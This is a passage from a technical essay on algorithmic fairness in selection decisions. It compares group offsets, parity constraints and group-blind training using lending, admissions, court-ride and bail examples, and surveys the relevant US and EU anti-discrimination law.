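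Equal selection rates and value-of-information fairness gave the second lender the same cut-off, but they can give different cut-offs when the groups' scores differ. Suppose group B's scores are spread evenly from 50 to 70 instead of 50 to 80, and the chance of repaying at each score is unchanged. The lender has 100 applicants from each group and money for 100 loans.

| Rule | Offset for A | Lowest score funded, A | Lowest score funded, B | Loans to A | Loans to B | Expected repayments |
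|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 0 | 55 | 66.7 | 83 | 17 | 75.8 |
| Credit score essential | −0.14 | 62 | 62 | 60 | 40 | 74.2 |
| Equal selection rates | −0.20 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 72.5 |

Before the change, both rules set a deduction of 0.125 and gave each group 50 loans. A lender that treats the credit score as essential now accepts that group B has fewer high scorers, and only makes sure that a given score counts equally for both groups. A lender committed to equal selection rates has to lower the cut-off for group B until the rates match again.

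The two rules differ only in whether a difference in credit scores may affect the number of loans each group receives. If group B's chance of repaying fell at every score while the scores stayed the same, both lenders would increase the deduction and fund the same people as before. Someone who thinks the scores reflect unequal opportunities has a reason to prefer equal selection rates, but could also keep value-of-information fairness and remove the score from the essential features. With no essential features, the general formula cancels the difference between the groups' average repayment rates of 75% and 55%, which gives a deduction of 0.20, the same as parity. The match is exact because predictions are equally spread out in both groups. If one group's predictions varied more, equal averages would not guarantee equal shares above a cut-off.

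Equal selection rates have a practical advantage, since an outsider can check them by counting decisions. Checking the deduction of 0.14 requires reliable data on how people with the same score would repay, including those the lender has never funded. Equal true positive rates also lack this advantage, because checking them requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

A parity target does not justify the treatment of any particular person. A lender might reject an applicant from group A with a score of 64 and accept one from group B with a score of 61, and it could explain this only by pointing to the group totals. With a common cut-off of 62, the lender could tell every applicant which score they needed.

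### Stating a preference

An offset can also express what the institution values, as Darlington's k did. Nilforoshan and colleagues use λ this way, as a bonus that a college adds to an applicant's predicted chance of graduating if the applicant is from an underrepresented target group. With λ = 0.25, the college would give up one graduate to admit four more students from that group.

The lender's table shows how many expected repayments the lender would lose at each choice of λ. If the lender adds λ to its objective for every loan to group B, it moves loans from A to B until the next move would reduce expected repayments by more than λ. It stops at 40 loans to group B when λ is 0.14 and at 50 when λ is 0.20. A lender that valued each loan to group B at an extra 0.30 repayments would make 67 of them and expect 68.3 repayments across both groups.

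Plotting repayments against loans to group B for every λ from zero upwards gives a *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The slope of the curve at any point equals λ, so a designer who picks a point also picks an offset. All three rows of the table lie on this frontier, at different trade-offs between repayments and loans to group B.

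The frontier starts at the policy with the most repayments. Making fewer than 17 loans to group B would also reduce repayments, so nobody with a λ of zero or more would prefer it.

### Causal constraints that leave the frontier

Many causal definitions of fairness rule out policies that would improve both diversity and graduation numbers. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants. In their model, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. For a college with λ = 0.25, they found the best policy under each of several causal constraints. In every case, another policy admitted more students from the target group and produced more graduates.

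They then prove that this is nearly always so for three families of constraints. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires equal admission rates for the two groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. *Conditional principal fairness* requires equal rates among applicants who match on selected characteristics, on whether they would graduate if admitted, and on whether they would graduate if rejected. The third family is path-specific fairness, described earlier, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case.

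Any policy on the frontier has one threshold for each group. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, imposes one condition on future graduates and another on non-graduates. The number of places and the first condition together determine both thresholds, so neither can be adjusted to meet the second. The second condition could still hold by coincidence, but even a slight change in how the non-graduates are distributed would break it. The same argument applies to ordinary equalized odds, which involves no causal claims. Two thresholds are enough to meet a single requirement, such as equal selection rates, and fill the places.

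"Nearly always" here means that a randomly chosen probability distribution would almost certainly not be an exception. The theorem assumes that the decision makers agree on how to rank people within each group and on who is worth admitting at all, and that each group includes some applicants worth admitting. It also assumes that predicted values vary smoothly, without many applicants sharing exactly the same value, so it doesn't cover cases like the first lender's four credit scores. For conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, the theorem also requires that the characteristics used to compare applicants take only finitely many values and that the relevant combinations of group and characteristics all be possible.

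A weaker constraint, *counterfactual predictive parity*, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. It can be compatible with the frontier, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it isn't when the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and both groups' predictions follow beta distributions with the same precision. Beta distributions are a common family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

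Path-specific fairness fails worst, because in the simulation it requires the college to admit applicants by lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select on age but still not on test scores, which is not what someone trying to protect applicants from biased tests would want.

These results count against the constraints only for people who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. Someone might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to keep race from influencing decisions at all, and the theorem doesn't show that they are mistaken. But it does show that they can't defend the constraint by saying it helps the target group get in, because another policy would admit more of that group.

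### Does value-of-information fairness stay on the frontier?

Supporters of value-of-information fairness could reply that it gives a reason for choosing a particular point on the frontier, whereas a stated preference only reflects what the decision maker wants. In the simulated admissions problem, for example, the offset of −0.070 follows from treating the test score as essential.

This reply works for constant offsets. If everyone in a group receives the same deduction, their order by predicted outcome stays the same, and the policy is a pair of thresholds on the frontier. (A deduction for the target group would be an exception, since it corresponds to a negative λ.)

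Offsets that vary with the essential features can put a policy below the frontier. Suppose the second lender, before group B's scores changed, also sees income and considers two applicants from group A. One has a credit score of 78, a low income and an 80% chance of repaying. The other has a score of 55, a high income and an 85% chance. The offset that cancels the gap at each score deducts 6 percentage points from the first and 17.5 from the second, leaving them at 74% and 67.5%. With one loan left, the lender picks the first applicant, who is less likely to repay. Giving the loan to the second instead would raise expected repayments without changing the number of loans to either group, so the policy is below the frontier.

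A designer has to choose between removing the incentive at every score and getting the most repayments for a given division of loans. Jørgensen and colleagues can justify the first choice because they regard the original objective as unfair and so needn't measure success by it. But a lender that still cares about repayments for their own sake may prefer a constant.

### Asking people how much they would trade

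If the size of an offset depends on preference, someone has to find out what people prefer. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, study this using the example of free rides to court. In the United States, a person who misses a court date can be arrested and spend weeks in jail, and some people miss court because they have no way to get there. A public defender's office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, might pay for rides but not have enough money for everyone.

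The obvious policy is to rank clients by how much a ride would raise their chance of appearing in court per dollar spent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues applied this rule to records of 65,193 court dates between 2017 and 2023 from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. They used age, race, charge, past appearances, distance from the courthouse and the date of the hearing to estimate each client's chance of appearing without a ride. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile in each direction and that everyone given a ride would appear.

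With an annual budget of $50,000, the office would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The rule is designed only to get as many people as possible to court, but under it the office would spend about 50% more per White client than per Vietnamese client. Requiring equal spending would remove this gap, but the office would provide fewer rides overall and more people would miss court.

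To learn how people would balance these goals, the researchers surveyed 297 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in sex, age and ethnicity. They described an invented place with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, in which Black clients live further from court on average and every client has a 75% chance of appearing in court if not given a ride. Respondents chose among five policies on the frontier, where getting more of one goal means giving up some of another. One policy produced the most appearances, and another spent equally on both groups.

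The great majority would accept fewer appearances in order to spend more on Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both favoured policies close to equal spending, but opinions varied widely within each party and within other demographic groups.

This suggests that a single rule, whether it maximises appearances or equalises spending, would disappoint many people. It doesn't settle whose preference the office should adopt, and averaging people's preferences may hide their disagreement instead of resolving it. The respondents were members of the public, not clients who might go to jail. They were also choosing for an imaginary place, so their answers can't simply be applied to Santa Clara's Vietnamese and White clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences are hard to measure and that people may be reluctant to put a figure on racial equality. They suggest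 showing people pairs of realistic outcomes and inferring the figure from their choices.

### From a preference to a policy

To act on a preference, the office needs to turn it into an objective. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues start with the benefit of each decision and subtract a penalty for every group whose average spending differs from the overall average:

U = E[benefit] − Σ λ_g · |average spending on group g − overall average|.

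With two groups and the same λ for both, the penalty is λ times the difference in average spending between them. While the office spends less per client on one group, each extra dollar for that group earns a bonus proportional to λ divided by the group's size. This bonus has the same form as the offset from a parity constraint, but it applies to dollars instead of selections. It disappears once average spending is equal, so a small λ moves the office part of the way towards parity, and a large one moves it exactly to parity and no further. Nilforoshan and colleagues' bonus continues even after spending is equal. The penalty can't represent a preference for spending more per Black client than per White client.

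Absolute values are awkward to optimise directly, so the researchers replace each one with an extra variable that must be at least as large as the difference in either direction. This turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With 1,000 kinds of client, 10 groups and five possible actions, solving it took one or two seconds.

The office would also have to know how much a ride helps each kind of client, and a new programme has no records to learn from. It could assign help at random for a while, but would spend much of its money on people who don't need it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead combine the linear program with a *contextual bandit*, a method that aims to make good decisions while learning from each one. After each client's court date, the algorithm updates its estimates of how well each kind of help works, solves the linear program again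 and uses the new policy for the next client. One version uses optimistic estimates for uncertain options, which leads it to try them until more data narrow the estimates. Another draws its estimates at random from the range consistent with the data so far.

The test of the method used 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients and a budget of $5,000. The algorithm could offer a ride, a public transport voucher or nothing. Both versions achieved better results than random assignment during the learning period and learned better policies from the same number of clients. In the optimistic version, spending per Vietnamese client was $3.36 below the $5 average without the penalty in the objective and $2.21 below it with the penalty, so a mild preference for equality removed about a third of the shortfall.

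Adding the penalty needn't require much more data. The office can calculate how much it will spend on each group from the policy alone, so it only has to learn the rides' benefit. A preference for equal appearance rates would be harder to act on, because the office would have to estimate both the benefit and the difference between the groups from the same outcomes.

The simulations assume the office sees each result before it decides about the next client. In reality, it might book a ride weeks before the hearing and have to make many other decisions in the meantime. The researchers suggest using early signs, such as whether a client confirms the appointment, or spending less until the first results arrive.

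They also question whether the office should have to make this trade-off. If it had enough money to offer everyone a ride, it would have little reason to equalise spending. Judges could also keep more people out of jail by not ordering arrests for missed court dates, perhaps with text-message reminders to keep attendance up.

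## When group membership may not be used in the decision

Most of the policies described so far set a different cut-off for each group, so the institution must know each applicant's group when it decides. The law often restricts this. But an institution can also use the protected attribute S before anyone applies. It can use S for *measurement*, by comparing the groups' outcomes in its records to see how large the incentive is. It can use S in *training*, by adding a group-dependent offset to the objective that a model learns to maximise. S becomes an *input* only when the institution gives the model each new applicant's group.

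Using S in training but not as an input looks like a good compromise because it lets the institution change its objective while still treating identical applications identically. Whether it works depends on how much of the difference between the groups the offset cancels.

### An offset for a group the policy cannot see

Suppose the institution adds wS to its objective, where S is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, but the policy sees only the application X. The expected value of selecting someone is then

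E[Y + wS | X] = E[Y | X] + w · Pr(S = 1 | X).

The policy scales the offset by the probability that someone with this application belongs to group A, instead of using the person's actual group. Two members of the same group can therefore receive different offsets.

The predicted outcome E[Y | X] depends on the same probability. If g(X) is the gap between the groups' expected outcomes among people with the same application, the total is

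E[Y | S = 0, X] + (g(X) + w) · Pr(S = 1 | X).

When w = −g(X), the second term disappears and the decision no longer depends on an estimate of anyone's group. This is why a deduction of 0.15 left the first lender with no reason to use the address, and why the corrected objective works in the parental leave example, where the employer cannot know S. With any other w, traits that predict membership still affect the decision.

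Value-of-information fairness doesn't guarantee that this term disappears, because it removes the gap among people with the same essential features, and the policy may also use other information. In the admissions simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, minority applicants are already more likely to graduate than majority applicants with the same test and résumé scores, and the offset adds another 0.070 in their favour. A university that could not use group membership would therefore favour combinations of scores typical of the minority.

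Suppose the first lender deducts 0.30 for each loan to group A, to lend more to group B than it would with a deduction of 0.15. If it sees each applicant's group, it ignores addresses and funds people in group A who score 80 and people in group B who score at least 60. Nine in ten members of group A live in the north, so if the lender sees only scores and addresses, it funds northerners who score 80 and southerners who score at least 60.

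| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Value if group is visible | Decision | Value if group is hidden | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, score 70, south | 65% | 0.65 | Funded | 0.635 | Funded |
| Group B, score 70, north | 65% | 0.65 | Funded | 0.515 | Rejected |
| Group A, score 60, south | 70% | 0.40 | Rejected | 0.535 | Funded |

The two applicants from group B have the same score and the same chance of repaying, but the lender funds only the one who lives in the south. It passes over the northerner for someone from group A with a lower score. Group B gets 56 loans and group A gets 24. Without the offset, a lender that saw only scores and addresses would have reversed those totals. The offset helps group B overall, but four of its members, all northerners, lose loans they would otherwise have had.

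The hospital's deduction of 15S, which does satisfy value-of-information fairness, can have stranger effects. S is 1 for the favoured group and −1 for the other. If the hospital can't see S, it has to estimate it from medical qualifications M′ and the interviewers' liking N′, which both tend to be higher in the favoured group. With the numbers used earlier, the average of S among people with given values of M′ and N′ is tanh(2M′ + N′), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The hospital then hires applicants for whom

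24M′ + 15N′ − 15 · tanh(2M′ + N′) ≥ 0.

Suppose an applicant from the disfavoured group has M′ = 0.2 and N′ = 0. A hospital that could see her group would give her a score of 19.8 and hire her, but one that can't see it gives her −0.9 and rejects her. It instead hires an applicant with M′ = −0.2 and the same N′, whose score is 0.9. The less qualified applicant is hired because the hospital treats good qualifications as evidence of membership in the favoured group, whose ratings it is trying to correct.

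Hiding group membership also prevents useful corrections, such as when a college needs to know an applicant's group to remove a bias from their grade. Jørgensen and colleagues think that no available policy is acceptable in that case and that the college should collect better data.

### Accuracy at the same selection rates

Many methods use group membership in training but not as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley call them *disparate learning processes* in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). These methods usually penalise or limit differences between the groups' selection rates instead of adding a fixed offset, but the effect on the objective is similar.

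Lipton and colleagues prove that such a method can never be more accurate than group-specific thresholds that select the same share of each group. Within each group, the thresholds select the people most likely to succeed, given everything the institution knows, including their group. Any other rule that selects equally many must replace some of them with people who are less likely to succeed. The two approaches are equally accurate only if they select the same people. In the lending example, the lender that can't see group membership expects 57.6 repayments, while a lender that could see it would expect 58 from giving each group the same number of loans (56 and 24).

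The theorem assumes the institution knows the true probabilities. With limited data, estimating them separately for a small group may introduce errors that offset some of the advantage.

If the other inputs reveal group membership completely, a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce the group thresholds exactly, so hiding S need not change the decisions. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses S openly. They add that these methods encourage designers to include inputs that predict group membership even if they do not predict the outcome.

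Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring records for 2,000 people, half of them women. In these records, employers had hired only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair on average, which had no bearing on the job. The researchers trained a model with a published method that limits the correlation between decisions and gender. The model nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired several men with less experience because theirs was long.

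The researchers then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Gender was hard to predict from the other data. Given a random woman and a random man, a model trained to guess gender would rate the woman as more likely to be female only 59% of the time. Even so, the group-blind method changed 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose applications resembled men's.

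*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that the method favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in subfields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is then at a disadvantage because fewer women have chosen that subfield.

Before any correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The group-blind method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% if the university accepted a loss of less than 1% in accuracy. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The percentages below give the protected group's rate of positive predictions relative to the other group's, so 100% means equal rates.

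| Prediction | Protected attribute | No correction | Group-blind method | Group thresholds with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Gender | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Gender | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

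In the credit card data, the group-blind method made the rates less equal and lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. Hiding S cannot be the only cause, since the uncorrected model did better on both measures. The method relies on approximations, and Lipton and colleagues were not looking for the best group-blind method. Their results therefore overstate how much an institution must lose by hiding S, although the theorem shows that the institution can't gain from hiding it.

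Group thresholds also have an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. An institution can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would have had without the correction. A group-blind rule can't guarantee this, because it doesn't use group membership.

### Group-blind affirmative action

Economists had reached similar conclusions by studying bans on affirmative action. *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality* (Chan and Eyster, 1999) models a college that values both student quality and diversity. Candidates come from two groups with different average qualifications and compete for a fixed number of places. If the college may consider group membership, it admits the best-qualified candidates from each group. If it may not, it still pursues diversity, generally by admitting some candidates at random instead of choosing the best from either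 group.

For example, the second lender gave group B 67 of its 100 loans when that group's scores stopped at 70 and the lender valued each loan to the group at an extra 0.30 repayments. If it sees only scores, it can favour group B only by favouring scores that are common in that group. Everyone who scores above 70 belongs to group A, while 60% of those below 70 belong to group B. The lender therefore does best by rejecting people who score between 70 and about 71 and funding more people who score just under 62.

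This gives group B 42 loans, only two more than under a single cut-off. The lender also rejects some people in group A in favour of others in group A who are less likely to repay. If it had to avoid penalising higher scores, the closest it could come would be a lottery that gives everyone within a range of scores the same chance of a loan.

Chan and Eyster find that a ban always reduces diversity in their model and may also lower average quality, so someone who supports a ban to raise academic standards could get the opposite. The result depends on the college continuing to value diversity. A college that dropped that goal in response to the ban would admit the candidates with the best predictions.

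*Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2003) uses data on students at several selective American colleges to estimate the short-run efficiency loss from pursuing diversity. The estimated loss is four to five times as large when colleges do not consider race as when they do. This is a ratio, so the loss without considering race could still be small in absolute terms. The data cover only students who enrolled, and the estimate leaves out any changes in how applicants prepare.

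### How the law treats each use

American and European law both distinguish, at least roughly, between measurement, training and input. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| | Measurement | Offset in training | Input to each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment | Permitted | Unsettled | Forbidden for adjusting test scores, and otherwise possible at most under a limited affirmative action plan |
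| US university admissions, for race | Permitted | Unsettled | Forbidden |
| EU employment | Permitted, with strict conditions for sensitive data | Unsettled | Forbidden, except for narrow forms of positive action |

The clearest rule on group-dependent scores is in the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, which amended Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Under the Act, employers may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to the US Employment Service, which had reported applicants' aptitude test results as percentiles within their own racial group. Applying one cut-off to these percentiles gives each group the same selection rate.

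The ban rules out Darlington's formula for employment tests, since subtracting k from one group's results adjusts that group's scores. The ban has no exception for biased tests. An employer who knew that a test understated one group's ability by a fixed amount could not add that amount back, and would have to redesign or replace the test. It is less clear whether a model that scores résumés counts as an employment-related test, but Title VII also has a general prohibition on treating people differently because of race or sex.

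The Supreme Court recognised a limited exception to that general prohibition in 1979 and 1987, when it upheld voluntary plans to correct marked workforce imbalances. Employers who adopted such plans could rely on guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, until the EEOC rescinded those guidelines in the summer of 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they followed the guidelines in good faith.

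The main authority for universities is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a university may not use race as a negative or as a stereotype, and that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others. American universities may therefore no longer add a fixed bonus, such as Nilforoshan and colleagues' λ, for applicants from an underrepresented racial group. They may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if the university connects it to that person's character or abilities.

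### Is training a model like designing a test?

Neither the 1991 Act nor the Harvard ruling addresses whether an institution may use race to train a model that never sees an applicant's race. The best argument for allowing it is that training resembles test design. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a police entrance exam whose designers had chosen which sections to count partly to reduce racial differences. The court upheld the exam because every candidate's answers were scored in the same way. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few black candidates had done well. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to design a test to be fair to all groups before giving it. Lipton and colleagues note that disparate learning processes fit this idea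 of designing for fairness in advance.

On this view, an employer that chooses its objective before anyone applies is in a better position than one that retrains its model after seeing which applicants it would reject.

The opposing argument is that the model uses other traits as stand-ins for race. When an offset does more than cancel the gap, the model gives credit for an address or a choice of subfield because it predicts group membership. The designers of the Nassau exam were choosing among sections that all tested for police work, and hair length is harder to defend that way. In the Harvard ruling, the Court also warned universities against doing indirectly what they may not do directly. In July 2025, the Justice Department issued guidance telling recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria can be unlawful if chosen as substitutes for race.

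Courts have allowed some group-blind policies that aim at diversity. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld new admissions rules at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, which reserved places for the best students at each middle school and hid applicants' race from evaluators. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. But the school did not fit its rules to data on individual students' race, and training a model with an offset does use such data, so the case doesn't settle whether that training is legal.

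An offset that exactly cancels the gap at every value of X is the easiest to defend, because it removes the incentive to use proxies without creating a new one, as a larger offset would. A court would still have to accept that using race to remove an incentive differs from using race to favour a group.

### The retreat from disparate impact

American employers have also had a legal reason to reduce differences between groups. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group and is not required for the job. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court decision, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The same Act prohibits employers from adjusting test scores by group and makes them liable for tests with unjustified group effects. Employers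 can comply with both rules by changing the test, which is one reason group-blind training appeals to them.

The federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. According to the opinion, employers only have to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. A challenger must then identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces less unequal results. Adding an offset would rarely produce such an alternative, since it usually worsens results on the employer's original objective. It could if that objective measured the employer's needs poorly, as with the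 hospital's biased ratings.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. The National Law Review notes that employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law. Former agency leaders dispute the opinion's reasoning and, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening.

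A different part of the law, Title VI, covers schools and other recipients of federal money, and the change there has gone further. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

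Employers may still lawfully measure differences between groups, although they may soon have fewer duties to do so. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring reports on the make-up of workforces. It also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers how to show that a selection procedure with unequal effects is related to the job. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. Neither step would stop employers from comparing groups in their own records. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that statistical differences still count as evidence of intentional discrimination under several agencies' new rules, so employers have reason to know of any differences in their records.

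Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, so a lender that wants to measure the gap between racial groups usually has to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates affect the size of the offset.

### Positive action in the European Union

EU law also prohibits unequal treatment by sex or ethnic origin, but it allows *positive action*, giving an underrepresented or disadvantaged group specific advantages to achieve equality in practice. The Court of Justice has interpreted this narrowly in hiring. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a German rule that gave women priority over equally qualified men, as long as the employer considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the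 underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one.

An employer may therefore use group membership to break a tie, which corresponds to an offset too small to outweigh any difference in qualifications. A larger offset conflicts with *Abrahamsson* if the original scores measure qualifications correctly. If the scores are biased, an employer could argue that the offset only reveals who is better qualified and gives no one an advantage. The hospital could make this argument for its deduction of 15S, but these rulings do not specify what evidence of bias it would need.

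Outside employment, the Court's ruling in *Test-Achats* (2011) ended the common use of sex as an input to insurance pricing. Since December 2012, insurers in the EU may not charge men and women different premiums, even if their average claims differ.

The closest precedent for training is *Badeck* (2000), in which the Court accepted selection criteria that apply to both sexes but tend to favour women, such as skills acquired through family work, when these are relevant to the job. The ruling supports choosing legitimate criteria with their group effects in mind, but it gives less support to a model that rewards an irrelevant trait because women are more likely to have it.

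Measurement and training both require data on group membership. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so an employer can compare men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The EU's AI Act adds an exception for finding and correcting bias. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary for that purpose. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must limit access and keep the data from other parties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other systems and to the organisations that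 use them, so the current wording is worth checking.

Because the exception covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, a provider could argue that it may use ethnicity to calculate an offset and train a model with that offset. But the exception applies only to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, so a provider that simply prefers a more diverse result may not qualify. Permission to process the data also doesn't make the resulting decisions lawful under discrimination law. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so the exception doesn't allow it to supply each new applicant's ethnicity to a system in daily use.

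## What offsets cost in total and who bears it

An offset leads an institution to select some people who are less likely to succeed than others it turns away. This usually reduces the total number of successes, often by only a few per cent. The total shows little about who gains and who loses, so the institution also needs to know how many people it selects from each group, how many of them succeed and fail, and how many applicants lose a place because of the offset.

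### A lender's accounts

In this example, the lender whose group B applicants have credit scores of at most 70 has 1,200 applicants from each group and enough money for 1,200 loans. Deducting 0.14 for each loan to group A gives both groups the same credit-score cut-off, while deducting 0.20 gives them the same number of loans.

| | No offset | Deduction of 0.14 | Deduction of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
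| Loans to group A | 1,000 | 720 | 600 |
| Repaid, A | 775 | 583 | 495 |
| Defaulted, A | 225 | 137 | 105 |
| Loans to group B | 200 | 480 | 600 |
| Repaid, B | 135 | 307 | 375 |
| Defaulted, B | 65 | 173 | 225 |
| Total repaid | 910 | 890 | 870 |
| Applicants who lose a loan | 0 | 280 | 400 |

With the smaller deduction, the lender receives 20 fewer repayments, a drop of about 2%. But 280 loans go to people in group B instead of people in group A. The people in group A who lose loans have scores between 55 and 62, the lowest among those who would otherwise have got one. People in group A with higher scores are unaffected, as are people in group B who score below 62.

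Group B's repayment rate falls from 67.5% to 64%, and group A's rises from 77.5% to 81%, although nobody has become more or less likely to repay. Someone who compared only these rates might think that group B had become less reliable.

Giving a group more places can also mean that many more of its members fail. In Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated college, the offset of −0.070 reduces the number of graduates by only 97, from 25,670, but 1,663 of the 2,057 additional minority students don't graduate.

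### What makes an offset expensive

With an offset of 0.14, each loan that the lender moves from group A to group B reduces expected repayments by between zero and 0.14. The average reduction is 0.07, so moving 280 loans loses about 20 repayments. The total loss is therefore about half the offset times the number of loans moved.

The number of people displaced depends on the offset and on how many people have predictions close to the cut-off. Doubling a small offset doubles both the number displaced and the average loss per displacement, so the total loss is about four times as large. If half as many people were close to the cut-off, the same offset would cause half the loss. Few of the hospital's applicants were near its cut-off, so even a large deduction changed few decisions.

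Better predictions can greatly reduce the number of repayments a lender loses by equalizing selection rates. Suppose the lender knew only each applicant's group. Group A repays 75% of the time and group B 55%, so the lender would make all 1,200 loans to group A and expect 900 repayments. Giving each group 600 loans would reduce expected repayments to 780, a loss of 120. With credit scores, the loss is 40, because the lender can find the better borrowers in both groups. With perfect predictions, the loss would be zero, because 900 people in group A and 660 in group B would repay, more than the 600 loans each group would receive.

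But perfect predictions remove the cost only if both groups have enough people who would succeed. With 1,500 loans to divide equally between the groups, the lender would have to make 90 loans to people in group B who it knew would default.

### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made an early estimate of these costs for decisions about whom to detain before trial. They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. A model estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years, using all recorded characteristics except race. Every policy in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk.

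With a single risk threshold, the court would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers found the best thresholds under three parity rules. They repeated the calculation on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of the records and measuring the results on the rest.

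| Detention rates made equal among | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 17% | 9% |
| Defendants who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Selection is a burden here, so the people displaced are those jailed in someone else's place. Equalizing detention rates raises the rate for white defendants from 18% to 30%, so about four in ten of the white defendants in jail would have gone free under the single threshold. An equal number of higher-risk black defendants go free instead, and the public bears the additional crime.

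The loss is smallest in the last row because that rule allows differences in prior convictions to affect detention rates. As with essential features, the loss depends on which differences the designer considers legitimate. If the designer considered every recorded characteristic legitimate, the rule would change no decisions and so cause no loss.

The 9% increase is in crime committed by released defendants, not in all crime in the county. The estimate measures crime by arrests and covers only the immediate effects of detention. The researchers note that courts have other options, such as supervising defendants outside jail or providing services that reduce reoffending.

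### Bonus points for university applicants in Chile

Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, found a much smaller cost for bonuses in university admissions. They studied a sought-after engineering degree at one of Chile's largest universities, which ranks applicants by a weighted average of school grades and national test scores. They had data on about 3,500 people who took the tests in 2017 and applied, and the first-year grades of about 3,000 students the university admitted between 2010 and 2014.

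The researchers first found the weights that best predicted first-year grades. They then looked for the bonus that maximised

average first-year performance − λ · |difference in selection rates|,

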